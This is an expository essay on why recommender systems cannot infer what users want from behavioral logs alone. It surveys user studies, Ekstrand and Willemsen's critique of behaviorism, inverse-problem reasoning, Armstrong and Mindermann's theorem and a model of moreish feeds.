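A high λ means a statement is a good indicator of its construct. β is the expected change in effectiveness, in standard deviations, when perceived quality rises by one standard deviation. With several statements per construct, the software can separate what the answers share from the noise in each.

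Suppose an experiment randomly gives some users of a video site personalized clips and the others random ones. In this example, with invented coefficients, personalization raises perceived quality by 0.6 standard deviations, and the coefficient from quality to perceived effectiveness is 0.5, so personalization raises effectiveness by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If users who find the system effective browse less, with a coefficient of −0.4, this lowers browsing by 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12. But personalized clips are also more tempting to open, and if this direct effect raises browsing by 0.12, the two effects cancel. An A/B test that counted clips opened would then show no difference between the versions, even though the personalized one gave users a clearly better experience.

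Knijnenburg and colleagues tested their framework in four field trials and two controlled experiments, and found that reduced browsing indicated higher perceived effectiveness. A company that measured success by browsing would have taken the same reduction as a sign of failure. They also found that how much feedback people gave depended on how they weighed the system's usefulness against their privacy concerns, so a user who rates nothing may be satisfied with the system but worried about privacy.

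Only the system version is randomly assigned, so the experiment shows that personalization changes perceptions, experience and behavior, but not that these changes happen in the assumed order. Someone who enjoyed a clip may then judge the whole list more favorably, in which case satisfaction raises perceived quality rather than the other way around. A good statistical fit cannot rule this out, because a model with some of the causal directions reversed may fit just as well.

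### What MovieLens users noticed

*User Perception of Differences in Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand, Harper and colleagues, 2014) used this approach to compare three common algorithms: user-based filtering, item-based filtering and a matrix method that, like the one by Hu and colleagues, describes people and films by lists of numbers. More than 500 MovieLens users each saw two lists of ten films side by side, each from a different algorithm. They said which list they preferred, compared the two for accuracy, novelty, diversity, personalization and satisfaction, and chose the algorithm they would like to use in future.

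Participants chose the item-based and matrix algorithms about equally often and the user-based one less. Their answers gave a reason that a count of choices could not have shown. They found the user-based lists more novel, and novelty lowered their satisfaction. Diversity raised satisfaction, as it had for some of the BookCrossing readers, and satisfaction predicted which algorithm participants chose.

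This is a difficulty for critics of obvious recommendations, who had asked for more novelty. One explanation, which Herlocker and colleagues also gave for Amazon's popularity, is that people need to recognize some titles before they trust a recommender's other suggestions. The study also measured first impressions, before anyone had watched the films. A questionnaire given at the moment of choice cannot record whether someone later enjoys an unfamiliar film that looked unappealing on the list.

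Such results also do not transfer easily between systems. BookCrossing members rated user-based suggestions higher than item-based ones, whereas MovieLens users preferred the item-based ones. The items, the users and the details of the algorithms all differed, and any of these could explain the reversal.

### The price of asking

Offline tests run on millions of records, whereas every questionnaire takes somebody's time. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a difference requires about 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² people per group. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a difference of 0.3 requires about 180 people per group, roughly the number Ziegler and colleagues had. Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,600. Studies of a few dozen people can reliably detect only large effects. Answers are also noisy, since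 people asked to rate the same film twice often give different ratings.

User studies may also be too short to reveal the effects of poor accuracy. Herlocker and colleagues cited an experiment by Turpin and Hersh in which people completed search tasks about equally well with a basic search engine and a much more accurate one. They suspected that people would eventually give up on the basic engine after months of sifting through its poorer results, but that a short laboratory session would not show this.

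Since January 2025, the news platform POPROX has emailed subscribers a daily personalized newsletter of Associated Press articles. Researchers can test their own recommenders on these readers, who have agreed to take part. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain that many people read only the headlines, so researchers cannot tell from clicks whether they were satisfied. POPROX therefore sends the same readers a short survey every week. For four weeks it rotates through perceptions, experience and whether the news met readers' needs, and in the fifth it asks about the readers themselves. To keep the survey short, the designers measure each construct with a single statement from an established scale, although using several statements would reduce noise.

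Even so, very few readers respond. Those who do are unpaid, and the team is considering incentives. These respondents are also probably keener than readers who skim the headlines and close the email, so the weekly survey may miss the people it was meant to reach.

### How far practice has changed

Evaluation has not moved very far beyond prediction accuracy, at least in published research. Said and colleagues cite a review of papers on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% used a single measure and over 70% used three or fewer, mostly in offline tests. Because these papers were about evaluation, they would be expected to be more thorough than most. RMSE has largely given way to nDCG, precision and recall, but the tests still measure whether a model can find what the user found before. The same is true of a newer task, predicting the next click in a sequence.

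Their 2025 paper repeats, nearly word for word, the statement in *Being accurate is not enough* that accurate recommendations are not always the most useful. They add that reviewers have rejected the premise of their own human-focused work because it showed no algorithmic improvement. Ekstrand also co-wrote the paper that named the critique of behaviorism and helps run POPROX, so they are not neutral on this question, but the figures from the review do not depend on their opinion. The alternative has attracted a little interest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, call for measures "beyond clicks", such as satisfaction and trust. Their first workshop, earlier that year, received 14 submissions.

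Accuracy scores look even more incomplete for recommenders built on large language models, which can discuss a request and explain their suggestions. Researchers have extended ResQue to conversational systems, adding questions about whether the dialogue is coherent and the replies are appropriate. *HELM* (Mehta, 2026) compared a recommender built on GPT-4 with a conventional one that used template explanations. The two had similar hit rates (the share of cases in which the hidden item appeared in the top ten), with 0.298 for the GPT-4 system and 0.312 for the conventional one. But the GPT-4 system scored 3.91 out of 5 on a combined measure of intent, explanation, conversation, trust and fairness, while the conventional one scored 3.08.

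Much of that gap comes from conversation, where the conventional system scored 2.45 against 4.35, unsurprisingly, since it was not built to converse. A more serious problem is that the scores came from 12 experts judging scripted scenarios, not from users judging their own recommendations. Each expert assessed 70 to 80 scenarios, which makes 840 to 960 assessments for a set of 847 scenarios. Few scenarios can have had more than one judge, which is hard to reconcile with the high agreement between judges that Mehta reports. An expert in film studies can tell whether an explanation is accurate and well written, but only the person watching can report whether the film suits their evening.

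## The argument of "Behaviorism Is Not Enough"

The title of Ekstrand and Willemsen's 2016 paper alludes to *Being accurate is not enough*, a 2006 critique of accuracy scores. Willemsen explained this in 2024 on the podcast Recsperts, adding that he and Ekstrand had seen more and more researchers work with click data alone. The four-page paper reports no new experiment and makes two arguments, one about what designers owe users and the other about what a recommender cannot do without asking users.

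The argument about values has five steps, of which they leave the fourth unstated:

1. Every recommender puts somebody's values into practice, most visibly in what it optimizes and how its makers measure success. A company that counts clicks has judged that clicks make a recommendation good.
2. Users who have no say in those values can only take or leave what they get.
3. Technology should empower the people who use it, which requires give and take between users and designers.
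4. Recording users' behavior does not give them a say, because nobody can use a click to object to the counting of clicks.
5. Designers should therefore ask users what they want and take the answers seriously.

The idea of reciprocity, or give and take, comes from Ursula Franklin, a physicist who wrote about technology and society (not the Franklin who studies preference change). For its point about values, "Behaviorism Is Not Enough" also draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who wrote about participatory design, in which a system's future users help design it.

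Their example is Twitter's move from a chronological timeline to a filtered one. Vocal users complained that the company did not understand how they used the service. Ekstrand and Willemsen ask whether the change would have been better received if those users had felt heard, but offer no evidence that it would have. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking, but that does not refute the argument, since people can use a service more and still object to how it treats them. The argument from values would hold even if asking users never improved recommendations, but it does not establish how much their answers should count.

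The practical argument depends on results:

1. A recommender trained on past behavior suggests more of what its users already do.
2. Some people want to do something different, and some applications exist to help them.
3. A log of the old behavior does not reliably show that a person wants to change it.
4. People can say what they want to change, at least roughly, if someone asks.
5. Such applications therefore need explicit feedback as well as logs.

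On the podcast, Willemsen gives the example of a man who eats a lot of hamburgers but wants to be healthier. A recommender trained on his orders will offer him more hamburgers. The paper lists other cases, such as people who want to change their taste in music, use less energy, or stop seeing posts that they read but only find annoying.

The claim that such recommenders suggest more of the same is a little too strong. If a delivery service has logs from thousands of customers who gradually moved from hamburgers to salads, a model could learn which dishes they ordered along the way. But the logs would not show which of today's hamburger eaters want to make the same change, so the service would have to ask them.

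### The Netflix example

Neil Hunt, then Netflix's chief product officer, gave a keynote at the same conference in 2014. In *Quantifying the Value of Better Recommendations*, he asked how to think about a recommender's value, for example whether it lies in finding hidden gems or in shortening the search for something acceptable. According to Tkalčič (2022), in *From Implicit Data to Cognitive Models for Recommender Systems*, Hunt said that Netflix optimized for hours of viewing, but that not all hours were equal and the company might be favoring addictive viewing over compelling viewing. Ekstrand and Willemsen took from the talk the point that hours watched cannot show whether a member gets value from the service or is addicted to it.

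Suppose two Netflix members each watch 25 hours a week. One is recovering from an operation and is grateful for the shows, while the other means to stop at eleven each night but goes to bed at two. Their logs can be identical, and retention doesn't distinguish them either, because both will pay again next month. Hunt and Gomez-Uribe nevertheless argued, a year after the keynote, that members who stay must be getting value from Netflix.

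The example works without data because one possible pair of members with the same log is enough, but it doesn't show how common the second member is. The best evidence on that is an experiment on phone use by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, described in Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026). Participants could set screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that actually constrained them and kept using them through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many people therefore want to use their phones somewhat less than they do, which is a milder and more widespread problem than addiction. The experiment did not test whether the same is true of films.

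### When words and deeds conflict

Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possibilities when a user says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case a recommender should ignore what she says and go by her behavior. Or she may be dissatisfied with her behavior and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on that behavior will reinforce it. If a Netflix member asks for documentaries and watches comedies every night, a recommender should suggest comedies if the first explanation is right and documentaries if the second is.

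Her log and her survey answer are the same in both cases. Asking which genre she prefers only reveals the conflict. To find the reason, someone has to ask her about the conflict itself, for instance whether she is glad at the end of the month that she watched what she did. Ekstrand and Willemsen list questions of this kind for future research, including whether users are satisfied with their choices in the longer term and what keeps dissatisfied users from acting as they wish.

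Their two explanations also assume that the log records her choices and the survey records her wishes. Either assumption can be wrong, and her wishes can vary from one evening to the next.

| Why she asks for documentaries while the log shows comedies | What would suit her |
|---|---|
| She misjudges what she enjoys | Comedies |
| She wants to watch fewer comedies | Documentaries, or an earlier night |
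| The few documentaries on her home page are dull | Better documentaries |
| Her son watches comedies on her account | Documentaries for her, comedies for him |
| She thought the question was about quality | Comedies, and a clearer question |
| She likes comedies after work and documentaries on Sundays | Either, depending on the day |

In "Behaviorism Is Not Enough", Ekstrand and Willemsen mention a lack of good alternatives. In 2024 Willemsen added that preferences vary from one evening to the next. He said he probably wants something different from Netflix when drinking beer with friends than when sharing a good bottle of wine with his wife. Brown gives six explanations for why a user might stay on a video for twelve seconds while scrolling. In one, the user's spouse has started talking to him, so the twelve seconds reflect no preference about videos.

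The advice to rely on behavior when users misjudge themselves is also hasty, because a person can both be wrong about what she enjoys and watch out of habit. In that case, neither her answers nor her viewing log is a good guide to her tastes.

Recent evidence suggests that people know their own taste in films fairly well. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, which from March 2023 to May 2024 asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. These ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' guesses (1 would be perfect), 0.34 with MovieLens's own predictions, and 0.54 to 0.59 with the predictions of recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Making a guess could have influenced the later rating. But members also made guesses about films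 that they had rated years earlier and now said they had not seen, and those guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, though some members may have half remembered the films.

The trained recommenders did about as well as the members at ranking one person's films. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, so the 277 people behind the 551 cases are an unusual group. They were also predicting how they would rate a film, which Netflix found with its star ratings is different from predicting what they would watch. The study therefore makes it less likely that the member who asks for documentaries is mistaken about liking them, but it cannot show that she wants to change how she spends her evenings.

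### Four places to ask

Ekstrand and Willemsen propose asking users for explicit input at four points. One is the planning stage, when users can tell designers what they want a news feed or a recipe service to help with. Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that users may not know what they want at this stage, but say they can respond to ideas. They want users' stated wishes to be a "third leg" of the design process, alongside expert judgment and A/B tests. They welcome A/B tests as an improvement on untested opinion.

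A service could also offer several recommenders, explain each one, and let users switch between them or mix them as their goals change. Researchers had already begun to test this idea on MovieLens.

Once the recommender is running, users can give it further instructions. A "must read" mark, for example, would ensure that a user sees everything certain friends post. As evidence, "Behaviorism Is Not Enough" cites a test of a news recommender called Buzzr, which gave more useful recommendations when it drew on readers' own subscriptions than when it drew on a broader pool of feeds. For users who want to change, the paper borrows a five-stage model from psychology: not yet thinking about a change, considering it, preparing for it, making it and maintaining it. Someone who has never thought about eating less meat might need information, and someone preparing to do so might need a plan. Someone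 who already eats less meat needs a service that does not suggest hamburgers. The paper also cites a recommender that matches energy-saving measures to what a household can do.

Finally, "Behaviorism Is Not Enough" argues that researchers should question users when evaluating a system, because A/B tests show how a change affected behavior but often not why. Willemsen's work with Knijnenburg found that people who browse less may be having a better experience, and he explained why on Recsperts. Users of a video service who got real recommendations found something relevant, watched it to the end and left, while those who got random ones kept clicking because they were lost. Another behavioral measure, watching to the end, agreed with the questionnaires, so a survey of some users can help researchers interpret the logs of everyone else. The paper also concedes that well-designed A/B tests can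 produce general knowledge and that badly designed user studies teach little.

Most of this is a research program, and its success depends on people being able to state their goals. Willemsen admitted on the podcast that users do not always give good answers, and that goals are even harder to measure than preferences because many are latent. His solution is participatory design, since people find it easier to say what they want when they are looking at a concrete proposal. That is plausible for a workshop of twenty people, but how to do it for a service with millions of users is one of the paper's open questions.

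The podcast's host asked about a food retailer that earns more from unhealthy products. Willemsen replied that customers who kept getting suggestions for them would eventually feel bad and might leave. The retailer's retention figures would show that loss but not the reason for it. If the customers stay, the retailer has little commercial reason to listen to them, and the only remaining argument for doing so is one from values.

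### Which self has authority

Ekstrand and Willemsen want recommenders to support users' "better selves", which they describe in two ways. One is helping people live the life they desire to lead, which leaves the goal to the user. The other, in the paper's abstract, is predicting what people "should choose or do" from now on to become healthier, fitter, greener and more culturally aware. This description sets goals in advance, including greater cultural awareness, which not everyone wants.

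Both descriptions assume that the wish to live differently has more authority than the habit. Brown defends a version of this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire, much like the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin discuss. On this view, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, so someone who acts on a bad habit, even a long-standing one, is not being true to themselves. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. But another lawyer might endorse her career on reflection only because her parents taught her to. Similarly, the Netflix member may wish she preferred documentaries because her friends look down on comedies. Brown partly addresses this problem by also requiring self-understanding, which is even harder to check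 with a survey.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) credits Ekstrand and Willemsen with beginning this line of research. It models each user with two utility functions, or numerical scores for how much each option is worth to her. One represents what she truly wants and the other what she chooses. But the first can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or other values. These may conflict, so a designer still has to decide which to serve.

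This invites the charge of paternalism. A designer who keeps showing documentaries to someone who keeps choosing comedies may be imposing his own idea of what that person should watch. Ekstrand and Willemsen do not discuss this objection, but they could reply that the service would be acting on a goal that the user stated and can withdraw. They could add that a service that maximizes hours watched is not neutral either, because somebody chose that measure. *Position* (2026), which proposes training AI assistants to improve users' well-being, similarly argues that users should choose how much the assistant pushes back, see reasons tied to their own stated goals, and be able to override it. The paper concedes that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people.

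The reply works for goals that users set themselves, but not for goals that a designer sets for them. The right to override also raises a problem, since many people in the phone experiment chose limits that they could *not* easily override. Suppose a member asks in the morning for one episode a night. Whether she can cancel the limit with a click at eleven that night determines whether the service follows her morning or her evening preference. Asking her which to follow doesn't settle the matter, because she may answer differently at the two times. One compromise is to let her cancel the limit at any time but delay the change until the next morning.

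### Later versions of the charge

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) call recommenders' reliance on behavioral data "narrow behaviorism" in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, a paper on the digital public sphere first posted in October 2024. They treat it as one of four faults of current recommenders, alongside mass surveillance, concentrated power and the erosion of users' control over their attention. They object partly because, as others have argued, behavior is a poor guide to reflective preferences.

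They add a point that Ekstrand and Willemsen mostly leave out, that a person can want public debate to support democracy, yet her feed may offer nothing she could click to express this. Each user may click on outrage although most would prefer a calmer forum. Asking users could reveal such wishes but would not settle their disagreements about what public debate should be like. As a remedy, the researchers propose recommenders built on language models, to which users could describe their values in ordinary words. They admit that they have no easy answer to the extra effort this would require, and that the evidence is mixed on whether recommenders cause the problems of online debate.

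Lerman broadens the criticism with the term "functional misalignment", a systematic mismatch between what a system is optimized to predict, which is observable behavior, and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. Ekstrand and Willemsen present the log as incomplete, but Lerman considers it biased, because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. A system trained on behavior therefore learns mostly from those reactions. If she is right, collecting more of the same data will not fix the mismatch, and better predictions may make it worse.

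The bias is plausible when someone pauses over a car crash, but less so when someone saves a film to watch next weekend, so its size probably depends on which actions a service records. Lerman also traces political polarization and poor adolescent mental health to this mismatch. She cites studies linking both to social media, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems. She offers the idea of a common origin as a framework for further research.

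Her remedy also goes further than Ekstrand and Willemsen's. She too wants researchers to ask people for their considered preferences, but she doubts that adding goals such as diversity or stable preferences to an engagement-maximizing formula can protect them, because she attributes the damage to the feedback loop itself. She therefore argues for limits on optimization, while Ekstrand and Willemsen would keep the recommender and its A/B tests and give users a say in both.

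## Why behavior alone does not determine what a person wants

A Netflix member who is grateful for watching 25 hours a week and one who regrets it look identical in the log. Telling them apart is what mathematicians call an inverse problem, which means working back from observed effects to their causes, as a doctor does when a patient arrives with a fever and no diagnosis. In a forward problem, the causes are known and the task is to work out the effects. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has an infection can predict a fever.

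Inferring what a person wants from a viewing log is an inverse problem, and many inverse problems are ill-posed. In the early twentieth century, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set three conditions for a well-posed problem: it has a solution, it has only one, and a small change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, and this inference can fail all three.

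Suppose a member picks a comedy over a documentary, a documentary over a thriller, and a thriller over a comedy. No ranking of the three genres fits her choices. The opposite problem arises with the two members who watch 25 hours, because at least two states of mind fit the same log.

As an example of an unstable solution, suppose a couple share an account. An engineer assumes that the hours of comedy they watch are the sum of the woman's interest, a, and the man's, b. In January they watch 10 hours, so a + b = 10. In February the man is at home 1% more often and they watch 10.05 hours, so a + 1.01b = 10.05. The solution is a = 5 and b = 5. If they had watched three more minutes in February, the total would have been 10.10 hours and the solution would have been a = 0 and b = 10, so the engineer would have concluded that only the man likes comedies.

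Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, apply this way of thinking to software trained on human behavior. They call a task an inversion problem if it requires inferring a mental state from behavior because the data do not measure that state directly.

### Sonar, a pantry and an X-ray

Kleinberg and colleagues think clicks are more like sonar echoes than like a video of a submarine's surroundings, although people tend to assume they can read clicks directly. A submarine commander who has no windows sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. To turn that time into a distance, she needs to know the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If sound travels at 1,500 meters per second, an echo that takes four seconds comes from an object 3 kilometers away. In colder water, where sound travels at 1,450 meters per second, the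 same echo means 2.9 kilometers. A thermometer would help her choose between the two figures, but a more accurate stopwatch would not.

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that records what its owner eats and orders more of it. It never runs out of milk, and it finds new foods that she likes. But she cannot stop eating Doritos once they are in front of her, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces these with more and more large bags. It correctly predicts that she will eat what it orders, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to. Greed does not explain the failure, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the manufacturer profits only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it.

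They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, which is close to reflective preference. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

Software that imitates experts has a similar problem. Developers usually train programs that read X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgment. The program learns to predict what a radiologist will say, including the mistakes, but a hospital wants the radiologist's expertise. A tired radiologist may not say what an alert one would, and some research suggests that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Yet as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how many hours the radiologist had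 worked. Radiologists may also make mistakes because they start to expect a positive X-ray after several negative ones.

The X-ray case is easier than the pantry case in one respect, because a later scan can sometimes show whether the patient has a fracture, but no scan can show whether the pantry's owner is happy with her snacking.

Ten years of pantry records would predict the owner's snacking very accurately, but they would still fit both an owner who loves Doritos and one who regrets eating them. Statisticians call this a lack of identification, which means that the data, given stated assumptions, fit more than one value of the unknown quantity. More records of the same kind would reduce sampling error but would not solve this problem.

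Adding more goals, as X does in its weighted sum of predictions, does not reveal what a person wants either. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that balancing goals cannot help when what matters is not being measured.

They also suggest that inversion problems may be more common than pure prediction problems, perhaps much more. As evidence, they cite the many biases psychologists have documented and an audit of Facebook's feed. But a list of biases shows how actions can depart from wants, not how often they do. As they acknowledge, automatic behavior usually serves people well. For example, a click on a train timetable is good evidence that the person wanted to know about trains.

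### One log, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result about this ambiguity. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, in which software observes a person's behavior and infers a reward function, a numerical score for how much the person wants each possible action in each situation. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's skills, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward function or the planner.

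For any behavior and any reward function, some planner, or way of turning wants into actions, connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that behavior whatever the person wants. A member's habit of playing comedies every night could therefore reflect different wants.

| What she wants | How her wants become choices |
|---|---|
| Comedies | She picks what she wants |
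| Documentaries | She picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She plays comedies regardless |
| Documentaries | She picks what she wants unless she is tired, and she is tired every night |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so a longer log of her behavior would add nothing. Their problem differs from other ambiguities in the field. For example, doubling every reward is harmless because it changes neither the best action nor the order of the person's preferences. Researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a person who chooses perfectly in enough different environments.

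Most people would immediately reject the idea that she always picks the opposite of what she wants. A natural reason is that it seems contrived, and scientists prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. The main result of the paper is that this principle does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take a program that encodes her real wants and her real planner. A short addition can run it to get her action in every situation, and another short addition can turn those actions into any of three absurd explanations:

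- She wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does, at every moment, and always does it.
- She wants to avoid everything she does and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Each of these explanations of a person's behavior is at most slightly more complex than the true one, however simple the true one is. Reversing both her wants and the planner that turns them into actions also takes only a few extra symbols. An observer who prefers simple explanations therefore has no reason to choose her real wants over their opposite.

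They also argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the argument is right, a preference for simplicity would favor a wrong explanation. They prove only that simplicity cannot pick out the right one. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language for measuring complexity, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is one character long.

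Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which behavior alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behavior. People constantly judge what others want and when others are acting foolishly, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. The theorem therefore does not rule out inferring what people want, but whoever does so has to defend the assumptions they rely on.

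Researchers in this field commonly assume that people usually choose the better option and that their mistakes are random. In the simplest form of this assumption, if a comedy is worth c to a member and a documentary is worth d, the probability that she picks the comedy is σ(c − d), where σ is the function that Bayesian Personalized Ranking uses. If she plays comedies on nine nights out of ten, the software estimates that she values them 2.2 units more than documentaries, because σ(2.2) = 0.9. But if she plays comedies because she is tired, she makes the same mistake every night, so a longer log makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

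### What a desire leads to depends on beliefs

The ambiguity arises even when a person is neither tired nor weak-willed. Philosophers found a version of it in the 1950s while debating logical behaviorism, the theory that to say someone wants or believes something is to say how she would behave in various situations. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each objected that what a desire leads someone to do depends on what she believes, and what a belief leads her to do depends on what she wants. Nobody can therefore define a desire by the behavior it produces without mentioning beliefs, or a belief without mentioning desires.

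Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use the example of Franz, who leaves his office and goes to Starbucks because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office does not. If he believed there was coffee in the office, the same desire would keep him there. A man who wanted to avoid coffee, and believed that the office was full of it and Starbucks had none, would make the same trip. Both men would be acting sensibly given their beliefs, although they want opposite things.

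A viewing log can record that someone played *This Is Spinal Tap*, but not whether she wanted a comedy or wanted a documentary about a rock band and did not know that the film is a spoof.

### A model of a scrolling session

Before *The Inversion Problem* appeared, three of its authors had worked out the consequences of weak self-control in a mathematical model. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe someone who goes through a feed one item at a time and has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The service wants only to make her better off, but it can observe only how long she stays. The model has four quantities:

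- v is the average value of an item to her deliberate side while she is still getting something out of the session.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still has something to gain from continuing. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- p is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, as with potato chips.

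Something that happens with probability 1 − q after each item takes 1/(1 − q) items to happen on average. With q = 0.9 she therefore wants 10 items, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. After that she can leave only when an item fails to hook her, so she goes through another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two phases gives her expected session length, T, and her expected net benefit, S:

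T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she does not visit at all and both quantities are zero.

Take two viewers for whom W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| | q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked viewer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 |
| Contented viewer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 × 0.5 = 7 |

The contented viewer and the hooked viewer have equally long sessions on average, but the contented viewer gets seven times as much value from hers. If the service then tries to lengthen sessions by making the hooked viewer's feed more moreish, the averages change as follows.

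| p | T | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

The user loses exactly one unit with every extra item. Until p reaches 5/6, each A/B test shows an improvement, and an engineer who picks the version with the longest sessions ends up with the one where the user gains nothing. If p rises any further, she quits, and this could not have been predicted from her session lengths.

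A more moreish feed can be better for her. If the more moreish items are also better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the average session from 10 items to 11 and increases S from 5 to 6. As p rises above 0.5, sessions keep getting longer, up to about 18.6 items, but S falls to zero. Session length is therefore a good guide to her benefit only until p reaches 0.5.

Session length can also be misleading when nobody is hooked. For someone who wants to fix a dripping tap, one clear video might help a great deal and let her leave, while a series of ten might keep her longer and help her less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length comes close to maximizing benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such a feed to salad. Finding out whether a real feed is more like salad or potato chips takes evidence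 from outside the model.

A service that looked at every session, not just the average, could do somewhat better. In the model, about 7% of the contented viewer's sessions end after one item, compared with 2% of the hooked viewer's. But other pairs of viewers have identical distributions of session lengths, so no amount of data on session length can distinguish them. The value v does not appear in the formula for T, so doubling it changes how much a viewer benefits without changing how long she stays, provided she visits at all. Swapping p and q also leaves the distribution unchanged. With v = 3, a viewer with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 wants 10 items, stays for 14 and has S = 16, while a viewer with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9 wants 5 items, also stays for 14, and has S = 1.

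Kleinberg and colleagues make several simplifying assumptions. They assume that the items are independent draws from one unchanging pool and that the viewer forms no habits. They also assume that she correctly estimates the average value of a visit, so she stays away as soon as visits stop being worthwhile. A person who tells herself every night that she will watch only one episode might keep returning even when S is below zero, and then the service would not even have her departure as a signal. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate side's judgment as her real preference, which raises the same question of authority as Ekstrand and Willemsen's "better selves".

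### Evidence that would tell the viewers apart

A service could tell a hooked viewer from a contented one if it collected other kinds of data, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several.

The service could ask each viewer how many items she meant to stay for. In the model, both viewers stay for 14, but the hooked viewer would answer 10 on average and the contented viewer 14.

The recommender system could also count visits. If the weather improves and W rises from 1 to 1.1, the hooked viewer's S falls to −0.4, so she stays away. The contented viewer's S falls only to 5.6, so she keeps visiting. If fewer people visit but those who do still have long sessions, the feed is probably moreish.

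Another option is to suggest a break in the feed. Viewers who are still enjoying themselves will carry on, but those who have had enough and are only hooked get a chance to leave. If many people leave at a break, that is further evidence that the feed is moreish.

A survey after each session could show whether longer sessions are better, but the results are easy to misread. In the model, the hooked viewer's ten-item sessions leave her 0.3 units worse off on average, and her twenty-item sessions leave her 1.1 units better off, because long sessions tend to fall on evenings when she had a lot to gain. A designer might conclude that longer sessions are better, although making the feed less moreish would still help her.

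All these tests depend on an assumption about the viewer's mind. For instance, a designer has to assume that a break interrupts the viewer's impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions cannot come from data alone.

*Recommendation and Temptation* makes a similar assumption about which titles people choose. In its model, each title has an amount of enrichment, its real value to the user, and an amount of temptation. Choices and ratings each depend on a weighted average of the two, and the model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. Suppose it counts for 30% in choices and 80% in ratings. A service that measured both scores exactly could then work out that a film scoring 3.8 as a choice and 6.8 as a rating has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2.

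If ratings gave enrichment and temptation the same weights as choices do, they would only repeat the choices. If the weights were nearly the same, small errors in the ratings would cause large errors in the estimates, as with the couple who share an account. It is reasonable to assume that ratings give more weight to enrichment, because people probably think harder when they rate a film than when they press play. But the scores cannot confirm this, because they would fit equally well with the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" exchanged.

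### The reply that preference simply is choice

Some economists would say that people have no preferences separate from their choices, so there is nothing further to infer from behavior. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer are the best-known recent defenders of this view, which they set out in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). As Dietrich and List summarize it, they hold that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices. They also hold that a theory has no content beyond what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. On this view, a preference is a convenient way to describe a pattern of choices, and it makes no sense to ask whether a person's choices match her preferences.

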